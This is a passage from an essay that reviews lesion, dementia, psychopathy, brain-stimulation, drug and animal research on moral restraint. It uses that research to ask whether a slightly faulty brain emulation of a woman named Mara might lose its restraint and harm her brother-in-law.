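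They seem to have less sympathy for a victim and less tolerance for being treated badly, which is a worrying combination in someone with Mara's grievance. The injury therefore affects more than restraint, since a person who is angrier about unfairness may also have a stronger wish to do harm.

The Vietnam Head Injury Study gives a better idea of how such anger is expressed. Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) compared 279 American veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans, using reports from the men and their families. Men with ventromedial frontal damage scored higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and those with wounds elsewhere. The total amount of brain damage made no difference to aggression. Most of the aggression was verbal, and physical assaults were less common.

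### Looking for a shared circuit

Some people commit serious crimes after a brain injury. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for cases in which the timing suggested that the injury caused the crimes, either because the person had no earlier criminal record or because the crimes stopped after treatment. They found 17 cases, 12 of which involved violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder.

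The 17 injuries were in different places. Nine were in the middle or underside of the frontal lobes, but at least seven didn't reach the ventromedial or orbitofrontal cortex. Darby and colleagues suspected that the injuries had disturbed the same network at different points. They traced each injury onto a standard map of the brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the injured spot.

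All 17 injury sites had links with the same parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. This pattern set them apart from 63 injuries that had caused other neurological problems. Another 23 cases, in which it was unclear whether the injury or the crime came first, gave almost the same result.

The network overlapped with regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, compare the value of options or work out what others are thinking. It didn't overlap significantly with regions for self-control or empathy. Taken at face value, this favours the valuation model over the brake model, because it suggests that the injuries changed what these people thought was worth doing but didn't affect their self-control.

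But nobody tested the 17 people themselves. The researchers inferred what had gone wrong in them from other people's brains, and Darby and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' moral decision-making may have been normal. *The origins of evil* reanalyses the same injuries using scans of people doing tasks, and reports that the resulting maps overlapped only weakly, by at most 29.4%. The shared network may therefore be less consistent across the injuries than it first appeared.

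The newest work examines the connections between brain regions. Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues, including Darby, compared 17 people who began offending after a brain injury with 706 people whose injuries had caused other symptoms. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the clearest difference was in the right *uncinate fasciculus*, a bundle of fibres that connects the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe with the orbitofrontal cortex. The injury touched this bundle in 71% of the offenders and 14% of the others.

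Those percentages make the link look more useful for prediction than it is. They come to about 12 offenders and 99 people who had damage to the same bundle and didn't offend. Suppose that one in every 100 people with a brain injury starts committing crimes. Among 10,000 injured people, 100 would offend, and 71 of them would have damage to the bundle. So would 14% of the other 9,900, which is 1,386 people. The chance that someone with a damaged bundle offends would then be

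71 / (71 + 1,386) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Filley (2026), in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, an account by some of the researchers, makes the same point in words and adds that most people who commit crimes have no such damage.

Filley also mentions studies in which strokes that damaged this bundle reduced people's empathy. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the network had little to do with empathy. It may be because measuring a network in healthy people at rest doesn't reveal all the effects of cutting a connection. In any case, the damage is unlikely to affect only restraint. *Frontotemporal networks and behavioral symptoms in primary progressive aphasia* notes that in one form of dementia, damage to the same bundle is associated with both apathy and impulsiveness.

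Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury*, gathered 61 cases in which aggression or similar behaviour followed a brain injury. The injury was linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in 47 cases, and 25 of those patients had committed crimes. In the other 14, it was linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in motivation. This second pattern resembled that of injuries causing *akinetic mutism*, in which people who aren't paralysed hardly move or speak because they have lost nearly all drive.

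This resemblance makes it harder to show that wishes and restraint depend on separate parts of the brain. The opposite dissociation would be a loss of drive with moral restraint intact. People with akinetic mutism lose drive, but because they hardly speak or move, they can't easily show whether they still care about right and wrong. If injuries to overlapping networks leave one person without drive and make another aggressive, drive and restraint may not be far apart in the brain.

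Most of what is known also comes from men, who made up 47 of Miller and colleagues' 61 cases. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, a survey of published cases, reports that men usually developed the condition after damage to the right side or both sides of the brain, while most of the women had damage to both sides. If this pattern is real, a fault only on the right side of Mara's copy would be less worrying than the same fault in a copy of her brother-in-law.

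### When conduct goes before memory

Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain and often begins in middle age. In its *behavioural variant*, a person's conduct changes early, often while their memory still works fairly well. A considerate woman may start shoplifting, or a shy man may make crude remarks to strangers.

Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies of offending in dementia and related diseases. On average, 52.8% of people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia had done something that counted as criminal, compared with 12.3% of people with Alzheimer's disease. In studies that measured both groups the same way, the odds of offending were about eight times as high in the behavioural variant as in Alzheimer's.

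The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes traffic violations, unpaid fares and public urination as well as violence, and most of the offences were minor. There were too few studies to give a separate rate for each kind of offence. The combined studies covered 236,360 people, but only 339 of them had the behavioural variant. Offending also seems to fall after diagnosis. In a large Finnish register, people already diagnosed with dementia offended no more than the general population and often less, perhaps because they were supervised.

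*Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, a Swedish study of misconduct in the two diseases, covers 220 patients whose diagnoses pathologists confirmed by examining their brains. Criminal and socially inappropriate behaviour was again more common in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, so misdiagnosis doesn't explain the difference.

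Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) found that 16 of 28 people with frontotemporal dementia had behaved in ways the researchers called sociopathic, including assaults and unwanted sexual advances, compared with two of 28 with Alzheimer's. When interviewed, the 16 knew what they had done and knew it was wrong, but said they hadn't been able to stop themselves. They claimed to be sorry afterwards but didn't act on it, and they showed little concern for the consequences.

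The two diseases suggest that memory and restraint depend on partly different parts of the brain. Alzheimer's can take away most of a person's memories and leave them polite, while the behavioural variant can weaken restraint and leave memory largely intact. Asking the copy about Mara's childhood would therefore be a poor way for the laboratory to test whether it was safe. But the behavioural variant also changes what patients want. Many become apathetic, and many want things they never used to want, like the man who starts wanting other people's sandwiches. If Mara had the disease, she might stop resenting her brother-in-law.

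### Could an injury release an old wish to kill?

Brain damage can weaken people's restraint. The claim that a copy of Mara would kill someone because she has long wished him dead goes much further, and there are several reasons to doubt that the clinical evidence supports it.

Most people with these injuries never do anything of the sort. Darby and colleagues cite studies that found violence or crime in about 9% of people with traumatic brain injuries and 14% of those with frontal injuries. These percentages include many acts far less serious than murder, and some of the people counted would have offended without the injury. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, says in Harvard University's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that they don't yet know how well an injury's location predicts crime.

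The published cases are also a skewed sample. An expert commenting on the network study, in a statement released by the Science Media Centre, noted that doctors tend to write up a single case only when the injury seems to explain something. A patient who behaves normally after having a tumour removed doesn't get an article. This skew matters a great deal when estimating how often restraint fails, but it does less to weaken the evidence that such failures can happen.

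The damage usually affects planning too, which is a more serious difficulty. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who broke rules and wasted effort when sent to run errands in a shopping centre, and others who came up with fewer workable choices when searching for a flat. In a card game where some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, patients kept choosing the losing decks. People with these problems would struggle to carry out a planned killing. But Mara's copy would only have to change a dose in a pharmacy's records, which takes hardly any planning and could be done on impulse, and these patients are often irritable and easily frustrated. An impulsive copy with that login could be more dangerous than an impulsive woman with a knife, because the woman's victim can at least run away.

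Blunted emotion may weaken the motive as well. Schneider and Koenigs report that veterans with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression than expected. A person who no longer feels much despair may find it easier to forget a lost house. But other patients had more negative feelings than usual, so the damage could either weaken or strengthen the motive.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to find someone who had wished a particular person dead for years before a brain injury, and who afterwards kept the wish and acted on it while otherwise behaving much as before. No well-known case fits this description. In the reports collected by Miller and colleagues that gave enough detail to judge, most of the aggression was an impulsive reaction to something that had just happened. But researchers haven't looked very hard for other kinds of aggression, and case reports seldom record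 what a patient privately wanted before the injury.

The closest case may be Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, most of them by shooting from a university tower. Four months before the killings, he told a psychiatrist that he was thinking of going up the tower with a rifle and shooting people, so he had the idea and held back for a while before acting on it. An autopsy found a brain tumour, but investigators couldn't establish that it had affected his behaviour. If it had, it might have given him the idea in the first place. He had also hit his wife before the killings, so he is hardly an example of a gentle man made violent by a tumour.

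The evidence is strongest for a general loosening of conduct, along with bad decisions and changed emotions. It gives some support to the worry that a copying fault could leave a copy less restrained than Mara. It is possible to lose only restraint while keeping the wish, the planning and the patience, but no patient has clearly shown this.

### Whether the patients judge without being moved

Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, thinks that patients like EVR refute motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong always brings some motive not to do it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argues that these patients make real moral judgements, because they reason normally and learned what moral words mean long before they were injured. Yet they don't act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged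 pictures. Roskies takes this as a sign that the motive is missing. She thinks the ventromedial cortex normally connects judgement with motivation, and that the injury has cut this connection.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008) that the evidence doesn't show this. The patients were mostly answering hypothetical questions about other people. To count against internalism, they would have to judge, in the middle of a real situation, that they themselves must not do something, and then feel no reluctance to do it. EVR also seems to have had trouble making decisions in general, even about which restaurant to choose, rather than a specifically moral problem.

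The skin response is weak support for Roskies's case. It measures sweat, and people can refrain from doing something without sweating. In the experiment by Damasio and colleagues (1990) that first reported the missing response, patients did not respond when they only looked at the pictures, but did when they had to describe them. The mechanism that produces the response was apparently still there but needed prompting.

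Roskies may still be right that the injury weakens the link between judgement and motive, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that no motive is left. Patients with adult injuries mostly stay out of serious crime, and they still reject selfish killings when asked. Kennett and Fine make the stronger case about internalism, but this shouldn't reassure the brother-in-law much, since whatever motive remains may be too weak.

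The disagreement suggests that observing a copy during ordinary work would be a better test than interviewing it. If the missing response returns when someone draws the patient's attention to what they are looking at, a copy might show normal restraint whenever a researcher asked about its brother-in-law, but much less when it was working through a list of prescriptions.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

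Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of empathy, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. *White Matter Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in a Japanese Community Sample* puts its prevalence at about 1% of the general population. Psychologists usually assess it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores emotional and interpersonal traits as well as impulsive and antisocial conduct.

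Psychopaths can't show that an adult's restraint can be removed, because they didn't start with a normal conscience and then lose it. The traits usually appear early in life, which makes psychopathy more like the Iowa infants' condition than EVR's. The comparison is loose, though, because Anderson and colleagues found their two patients impulsive and almost childlike in their misdeeds, whereas psychopaths are often calculating. But psychopaths might show that a mind can have ordinary desires and intelligence, know that killing is wrong, and have little besides that knowledge to hold it back. Researchers have disagreed for 30 years about whether psychopaths do know that killing is wrong.

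James Blair tested this in 1995 using a distinction that most children grasp by about the age of four. Talking in class is wrong only if the teacher forbids it, but hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about acts of both kinds, and the psychopaths didn't distinguish between the two kinds. They said that all the acts were wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

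Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prison inmates a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which half. Telling inmates the proportion removed the incentive to condemn every act in order to seem strict. Those with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although some traits, including emotional coldness, were linked to worse performance.

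This shows that many psychopaths know what other people consider morally wrong, but it can't show that they consider it wrong themselves. They might be using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to mean only what others call wrong, and a multiple-choice test would not detect this.

Larger reviews suggest the gap in moral judgement is real but small. Jared Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) pooled 23 studies and found correlations of less than 0.2 between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. A correlation of 0.2 would mean psychopathy accounted for 4% of the variation in moral judgement. If psychopaths behave much worse than other people, a failure to know right from wrong can explain only a little of the difference. This broadly fits Cima and colleagues' view that psychopaths mostly lack concern about right and wrong.

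Brain scans suggest a possible link between psychopathic people and the injured patients. Wolf, Pujara and colleagues (2015), in *Interpersonal traits of psychopathy linked to reduced integrity of the uncinate fasciculus*, scanned 147 prisoners and found that the more psychopathic ones had weaker signs of intact structure in the right uncinate fasciculus, the bundle that Kletenik and colleagues later singled out. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* lists several studies with similar results. But *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* describes early studies that found the opposite in teenagers with serious conduct problems. The bundle may mature unusually fast in such teenagers, or the link may be less reliable than it looks. An editor who wanted a ruthless copy of Mara could not count on getting a competent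 psychopath just by weakening this connection.

Some critics doubt that the diagnosis identifies a single condition. Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke (2010) object that the checklist counts criminal behaviour towards the score, which makes it circular to explain someone's crimes by their psychopathy. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of brain structure in psychopathy and found that most results were null and that later reviews rarely mentioned the null results. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, one of Jalava's co-authors, argues that there is little good evidence for the popular picture of psychopaths as people without a conscience.

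The critics are probably right that "psychopath" covers people with quite different problems. One may feel nothing when others suffer, another may feel something but act before the feeling can influence them, and a third may have grown up among violent people. All three could get the same score. If Mara's copy also scored high, the laboratory would have good reason to cancel the copy's pharmacy login, but the staff still wouldn't know what had gone wrong or how to repair it.

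## Experiments that change restraint: brain stimulation, drugs, animal circuits and bodily signals

Neurologists can't choose the brain injuries they study. A tumour or a stroke usually damages several abilities at once, and nobody measured the patient's conduct beforehand. Experimenters can avoid most of these problems. They recruit ordinary people and randomly give them either a real treatment, which wears off within minutes or hours, or a fake one. If the treated group behaves worse, the treatment is the most likely explanation, since only chance decided who received it.

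These experiments are limited because they produce only small changes and the stakes are low. Volunteers split money, roll dice or give one another mild electric shocks. Small changes are still worth studying, because only a copy with a fairly slight fault would work well enough to be dangerous.

### Conduct can change while judgement stays the same

In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues had 52 people play the ultimatum game, accepting or rejecting another player's offers from a pot of 20 Swiss francs. Before playing, 36 of them had 15 minutes of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. At the slow rate the researchers used, the pulses quieten the area under the coil for several minutes afterwards. The researchers stimulated the right *dorsolateral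 prefrontal cortex*, the upper outer part of the front of the brain, in 19 people and the same area on the left in 17. The other 16 had a sham treatment.

The lowest offer was 4 francs out of 20. People accepted it 9.3% of the time after sham stimulation, 14.7% after stimulation on the left and 44.7% after stimulation on the right. Yet all three groups rated the offer as equally unfair immediately after the game. People with a disrupted right side also accepted the 4 francs almost as quickly as an even split, while the others hesitated. When a computer had picked the offer at random, so nobody was to blame, the stimulation made no significant difference.

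This looks like a mild, temporary version of what might happen to Mara's copy, since people's conduct changed while their judgement stayed the same. Knoch and colleagues conclude that the right side of this region helps people override selfish impulses, which sounds like the brake model. But they add that by "inhibition" they mean only that the region reduces the weight of self-interest in a decision, which is closer to the valuation model. The experiment can't show which model is correct.

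This is also a strange restraint to lose, because it involves punishing someone at one's own expense. Someone who refuses 4 francs out of 20 gives up 4 francs to cost the other player 16, and the people with a disrupted right side had become less willing to do this to someone who had insulted them. A copy of Mara with this fault might be easier to buy off. If her brother-in-law offered a small part of what the house was worth, the copy might take it and drop the matter, while still thinking he had behaved disgracefully.

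Stimulation can also make people more honest. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the brain, which can make neurons more likely to fire, depending on how the current flows. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, used it on the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex while people rolled dice and reported their own results, knowing they could earn more by lying. Cheating fell by more than half. In a follow-up experiment with 156 people, the current reduced cheating when the liar kept the money but not when it went to someone else.

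About 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity, and the University of Zurich reports that stimulation didn't change their number. Alain Cohn, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that only people who felt a moral conflict responded to it. If he is right, this kind of stimulation can strengthen an existing concern but can't create one. In that case, a laboratory whose copy of Mara had stopped caring about other people couldn't repair the copy just by increasing activity in this region. However, someone who lies on every roll may still feel torn, so the experiment doesn't show that the 8% had no conscience.

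### Saying you would not do it

In *Stimulation of the prefrontal cortex reduces intentions to commit aggression* (2018), Choy, Raine and Hamilton measured something closer to violence, the intention to commit assault. They gave 39 healthy adults 20 minutes of current over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and another 42 a sham treatment that stopped after 30 seconds. Neither the participants nor the person running the session knew who had received which. Participants then read one story about a physical assault and one about a sexual assault, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to do what the main character did. Medical Xpress' *Brain stimulation decreases intent to commit physical, sexual assault* (2018) reports that stimulation lowered these ratings by 47% for the physical assault and 70% for the sexual assault.

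These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. If people in the sham group rated their likelihood of committing the physical assault at an average of 1 out of 10, a 47% reduction would bring the average to about 0.5. Both groups would be saying that they almost certainly wouldn't do it.

More importantly, rating how likely one is to commit violence is different from committing it. A volunteer reading a story in a laboratory isn't angry with anyone, has nobody to hit and knows which answer sounds decent. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that people's moral choices when the consequences are real can differ sharply from their choices in hypothetical cases. The stimulation experiment also tested aggressive behaviour, but Choy said in Healio's *Brain stimulation may reduce intent to commit violence* (2018) that the reductions were limited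 to intent. A copy of Mara that had lost its restraint but still knew which answer sounded decent would rate its chance of poisoning anyone at 0, even if it planned to poison someone.

In *The Scientist*, Charuchandra, in *Brain Stimulation Reduces Feelings of Aggression*, quotes Raine as saying that the stimulation "puts the brakes on" the impulse to act aggressively. But the stimulated group also judged the assaults to be more wrong, and this accounted for 31% of the effect on intentions. So the current may have changed people's opinion of violence as well as their control over it. (It may also have worked the other way round. Someone who has just said they would never do a thing may then be inclined to call it worse.)

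Knoch and colleagues changed people's behaviour without changing their judgements, whereas this experiment changed people's judgements and stated intentions but didn't reduce their aggression. These results make it hard to believe that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex plays one simple role in moral restraint.

### Results that are hard to repeat

Five years later, Choy, Tan and Wong (2023), in *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression*, tested whether more stimulation would change behaviour. They gave 88 healthy adults real or sham stimulation once a day for three days over the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that surgeons had damaged in EVR. Participants then played a game in which a fictitious opponent kept stealing their points. They could earn points, protect the ones they had or take points from the opponent without gaining any themselves.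 Overall, the stimulated group was no less aggressive than the sham group. Stimulation was followed by less aggression in men but not in women. This difference appeared in only half of the sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Other attempts to change restraint with brain stimulation have been no more successful. *No effects of bilateral tDCS over inferior frontal gyrus on response inhibition and aggression* tested 69 people and found no effect on either. In another experiment with 153 people, some of whom had drunk alcohol, stimulating the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made the sober participants more aggressive. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes the effects of prefrontal stimulation on deception as contradictory and negligible.

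Casula, Milazzo and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*. They reviewed 17 randomised, sham-controlled experiments and call the evidence promising, but warn that the methods vary too much to rule out other explanations. Such reviews can also overstate effects, because experiments that find nothing often stay unpublished. When researchers pooled studies of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and prosocial behaviour and corrected for unpublished null results, the data favoured no effect over some effect by about four to one. Another pooled analysis, of direct current only, found small effects and little sign of missing studies. In it, inhibitory current reduced prosocial behaviour by about 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average person to roughly the 42nd percentile.

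On balance, these experiments give only weak support to the idea that moral restraint depends on this part of the brain, and even weaker support to the idea that editing a copy would fail. Scalp electrodes send a faint current through skin and bone that spreads across millions of neurons, whereas someone editing an emulation could change any neuron by any amount without changing its neighbours.

Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, argue that moral behaviour comes from several interacting networks rather than a single capacity. They expect stimulation meant to improve people's conduct would sometimes make it worse. A company trying to make Mara's copy more cooperative could therefore weaken its restraint by accident, even if its edits were precise.

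### The price of a stranger's pain

Drug experiments have produced a more exact measure of how much people mind hurting someone. The psychologist Molly Crockett designed a task in which people choose between amounts of money and numbers of electric shocks. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used it with pairs of people who arrived separately and never saw each other. The researchers adjusted the shocks until they were mildly painful but bearable. One person, the decider, then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the stranger in half the choices and to the decider in the rest. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out, so any choice could have real consequences.

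The researchers described the choices with a formula. Write Δm for the extra money in an option, Δs for the extra shocks, and κ for the weight that the person places on harm, which lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out a term for people's general dislike of losses, the value of taking the option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

Someone with κ = 0 will accept any number of shocks for a penny, while someone with κ close to 1 will give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

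A person is indifferent when the two terms are equal, which happens when the payment per shock, in pounds, is κ/(1 − κ). In the first of the two studies, people given a placebo needed about 44p for each shock to the stranger, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.31. People given a single 30 mg dose of *citalopram*, a common antidepressant that makes serotonin last longer between neurons, needed about 73p, or a κ of about 0.42.

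Suppose the decider can earn an extra £6 by giving the stranger ten more shocks. For a typical person on the placebo, this is worth

0.69 × 6 − 0.31 × 10 = 1.04,

so they take the money. For a typical person on citalopram, it is worth

0.58 × 6 − 0.42 × 10 = −0.72,

so they turn it down. Both people know exactly the same facts about the shocks, and each has the same wish for £6.

Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram on 89 people, 43 of whom got the drug. Over the whole task, those on citalopram gave a stranger 35 fewer shocks on average than those on the placebo. They also gave themselves 30 fewer, so the drug seems to make people more averse to harm, whoever suffers it. The drug didn't change how much the shocks hurt.

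The other study gave 86 people either a placebo or *levodopa*, which the brain turns into dopamine. Most people want more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, a preference called hyperaltruism. In the levodopa group this preference was too small to detect, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the task than people on the placebo did. The effect was weaker than citalopram's and only just statistically significant, so the experiment is worth repeating.

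### Why a change of weight is not a failed brake

In half the choices, people had to press a key to add shocks. In the other half, the option with more shocks went ahead unless they pressed a key to prevent it, so holding back a movement did not always spare someone pain. If citalopram had simply made people slower to act, it would have reduced harm only when harming required an action. The researchers found that slower action couldn't explain the result.

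This fits the valuation model well, because the drug seems to have changed how much the harm counted. It rules out a crude brake that only stops movement, but it is harder to rule out one that opposes a selfish decision earlier, before the person starts to move. The researchers' formula predicted about 84% of choices in the citalopram study. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that, among the models Crockett's group compared, one with separate weights for harm to oneself and harm to others described people's choices best. But since the researchers described choices in terms of weights from the start, a good fit can't prove that brains contain such weights.

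This evidence does little to weaken the exclusion model. Nearly everyone can put a price on a mild shock to the wrist, but that doesn't mean they have a price for killing a relative.

### What slightly wrong serotonin could do to a copy

A serotonin fault might change the copy's moral choices without noticeably upsetting its sleep or mood. Crockett found that a single dose of citalopram raised the price people put on a stranger's pain by about two thirds, while their ratings of their own feelings on 16 scales showed no reliable change. They couldn't tell whether they had taken the drug.

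So an emulation of Mara might contain every serotonin neuron and receptor but clear serotonin away a little too fast. Its κ could then be lower than Mara's, even though an inspection would find no parts missing. This error would leave the emulation sane but slightly more willing to hurt people, unlike the hormonal errors that Hanson worried would drive a brain model mad.

No one has shown that lowering serotonin activity would make an emulation mind harm less. Crockett and colleagues found that raising it made people mind harm more, but that doesn't prove that lowering it would have the opposite effect. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* offers some support for the idea, describing experiments in which modest serotonin depletion removed people's usual tendency to hold back when threatened with something unpleasant. However, *Risperidone versus placebo for aggression following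 traumatic brain injury* notes that trials of drugs for aggression haven't supported the simple theory that more serotonin or less dopamine makes people calmer. Crockett and colleagues also expect the drugs they tested to work differently in psychiatric patients than in healthy volunteers, and a faulty emulation might respond differently from both.

A small drop in κ could matter more than it seems, because people don't always choose the option they value most. Crockett's formula allows for this by turning value into a probability. Ignoring a small allowance for inattention, the chance of taking an option is

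P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γΔV)),

where γ measures how consistently the person follows their own values. In the earlier example with invented numbers, killing her brother-in-law was worth −3 to Mara. If γ is 4, the chance that she does it on any one occasion is about 6 in a million. Now let the weight in that example fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in the copy. Killing him is worth 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1, so the copy still thinks it a bad idea, but the chance is now about 18 in a thousand, or nearly 3,000 times as high. A copy running 260 times as fast as Mara would also have many more occasions.

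Taken literally, this calculation implies that every decent person has a small chance of committing murder whenever they open the medicine cabinet. That seems wrong, which suggests that the valuation model works better for shocks at 44p each than for killing. On the exclusion model, Mara has no such chance because she never considers killing as an option.

If a laboratory worried that the copy might give pain a different weight, it could have Mara do Crockett's task before the scan and give the copy the same choices afterwards. A copy with a fault that had the opposite effect to citalopram would accept too little money for causing a stranger pain, and too little for suffering pain itself. A fault that acted like levodopa would be easier to miss, because the copy might protect itself as carefully as Mara did and treat only other people worse.

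The task would not show how the copy behaves when a harmful act doesn't look harmful. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) found that people rely more on *model-free* learning when learning to avoid hurting someone else than when learning to avoid hurting themselves. In this kind of learning, an action that has turned out badly comes to seem bad without the person working out its consequences. Over her lifetime, Mara has learned this way about pushing, shouting and letting go of a child's hand near a road, but probably never about changing a number in a database. If her restraint depends largely on these lessons, even a perfect copy might feel little reluctance about changing the pharmacy records until it stopped to think.

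### Switching on attack in mice

Researchers can interfere with the brain far more precisely in mice. In *optogenetics*, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off with light from a fibre in the brain. Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used this method in 2011 on a small part of the hypothalamus in male mice. When the light came on, the mice attacked females, which males normally court, and even an inflated glove. Temporarily silencing the region with a different method reduced ordinary fighting between males.

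Casula and colleagues describe this part of the hypothalamus as one part of a wider attack circuit. Stimulating a neighbouring area seems to make an animal aroused and ready to fight without making it attack. When researchers suppressed the *periaqueductal gray*, an area further down that helps to control the jaw, mice still went straight for their opponent but failed to bite. They failed because they were unable to bite, not because they were showing restraint.

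Signals from the front of the brain regulate the circuit. Activating the medial prefrontal cortex makes male mice fight less, and inhibiting it makes them more aggressive. *Neurobiology of Aggression* describes an experiment in which van Heukelum and colleagues activated a neighbouring region, the anterior cingulate cortex, in abnormally aggressive mice and almost completely stopped their attacks.

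These experiments are the best evidence that the urge to attack and the control of that urge depend on partly different circuits. Researchers can raise aggression by acting on either set of circuits, as the brake model predicts. The experiments also fit Byrnes's view that the hypothalamus, part of his steering subsystem, contains many special-purpose circuits. A laboratory that modelled the hypothalamus well but its prefrontal connections badly could plausibly produce a bad-tempered copy.

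Even within the hypothalamus, though, Lin and colleagues found neurons for fighting and neurons for mating mixed together in the same small area. In 2014, Anderson's group reported that weak stimulation of one type of neuron there made male mice mount other mice, while stronger stimulation made them attack. Turning down cells like these to reduce a copy's aggression might also change its sexual behavior.

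Calling the prefrontal control of attack a mouse's conscience would also be a mistake. A mouse that stops fighting may be frightened, tired or losing. Casula and colleagues don't mention right and wrong when they explain why an animal needs to control its aggression. They say that it has other goals, that circumstances change, and that fighting uses up energy.

The attacks also differ from the kind of violence at issue in Mara's case. They start within seconds of the light coming on and resemble what psychologists call *reactive* aggression, which is unplanned and angry. A person who kills to settle an old grievance shows *proactive* aggression, which has a goal and often a plan. Casula and colleagues note that proactive aggression draws on areas for planning, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the same region that researchers stimulate in the hope of making people less violent.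 The mouse experiments are therefore better evidence about whether Mara's copy would lash out at a rude technician than about whether it would quietly alter a prescription.

### A copy without a stomach

All these experiments change the brain or its chemistry. Some people think restraint also needs a body, and that a brain running as software would lose it even if every neuron were simulated accurately.

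The best-known theory behind this objection is Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which he developed to explain patients like EVR. The body reacts to a bad outcome with a faster heartbeat, sweat or a sinking stomach, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns which situations go with which reactions. Later, thinking of a similar option sets off the reaction again, and the person feels uneasy and backs away before working out why. If Mara's stomach turns when she imagines an extra handful of pills, that is a somatic marker. A copy without a stomach might have the same thoughts without feeling uneasy.

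Damasio and his colleagues found support for the theory in the card game where patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing decks. Healthy players started to sweat slightly before reaching for one of those decks, and the patients didn't. But Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. Players may have sweated because they knew a deck was bad, rather than avoided it because they sweated.

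A more direct test is to study people whose brains get less feedback from their bodies. If the lurch in the stomach restrains people, these people should make worse decisions. In 2001, Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the card game to people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, which cut off much of the feeling from the body. They played about as well as uninjured people. In *pure autonomic failure*, a rare disease, the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and blood pressure degenerate, so the body largely stops producing the reactions that Damasio describes. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested patients with the disease on gambling and on understanding other people, and concluded that neither depends critically on feedback from these reactions.

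Drugs that calm the body don't seem to make people more ruthless. In 2013, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave volunteers propranolol, which slows the heart, and asked them about dilemmas in which someone could save several lives by harming one person. If a pounding heart held people back, the drug should have made the harm seem more acceptable, but volunteers who took it found the harm less acceptable. Propranolol also acts inside the brain, so the study doesn't isolate the body's role.

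Losing feedback from the body may weaken anger as well as restraint. George Hohmann, a paralysed psychologist, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries in the 1960s. Many said their anger and fear had become less intense, especially those with injuries high on the spine, and one described a cold, purely mental anger. Later researchers found that people with such injuries still have strong emotions, so the effect may be small. If the effect is real, a copy without a body might resent the brother-in-law less intensely than Mara does.

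All of these people still received some signals from their bodies. After a spinal injury, the brain still gets signals from the face, and from the heart and gut through the vagus nerve, which doesn't run through the spinal cord. Patients with autonomic failure can still feel when they are hit. A copy with no body would lose far more of these signals, and no human case shows what that does to a person. The samples are also small, and choosing cards is a poor substitute for deciding whether to hurt someone. Still, many people live for decades after a spinal injury, and doctors don't list callousness among the usual consequences.

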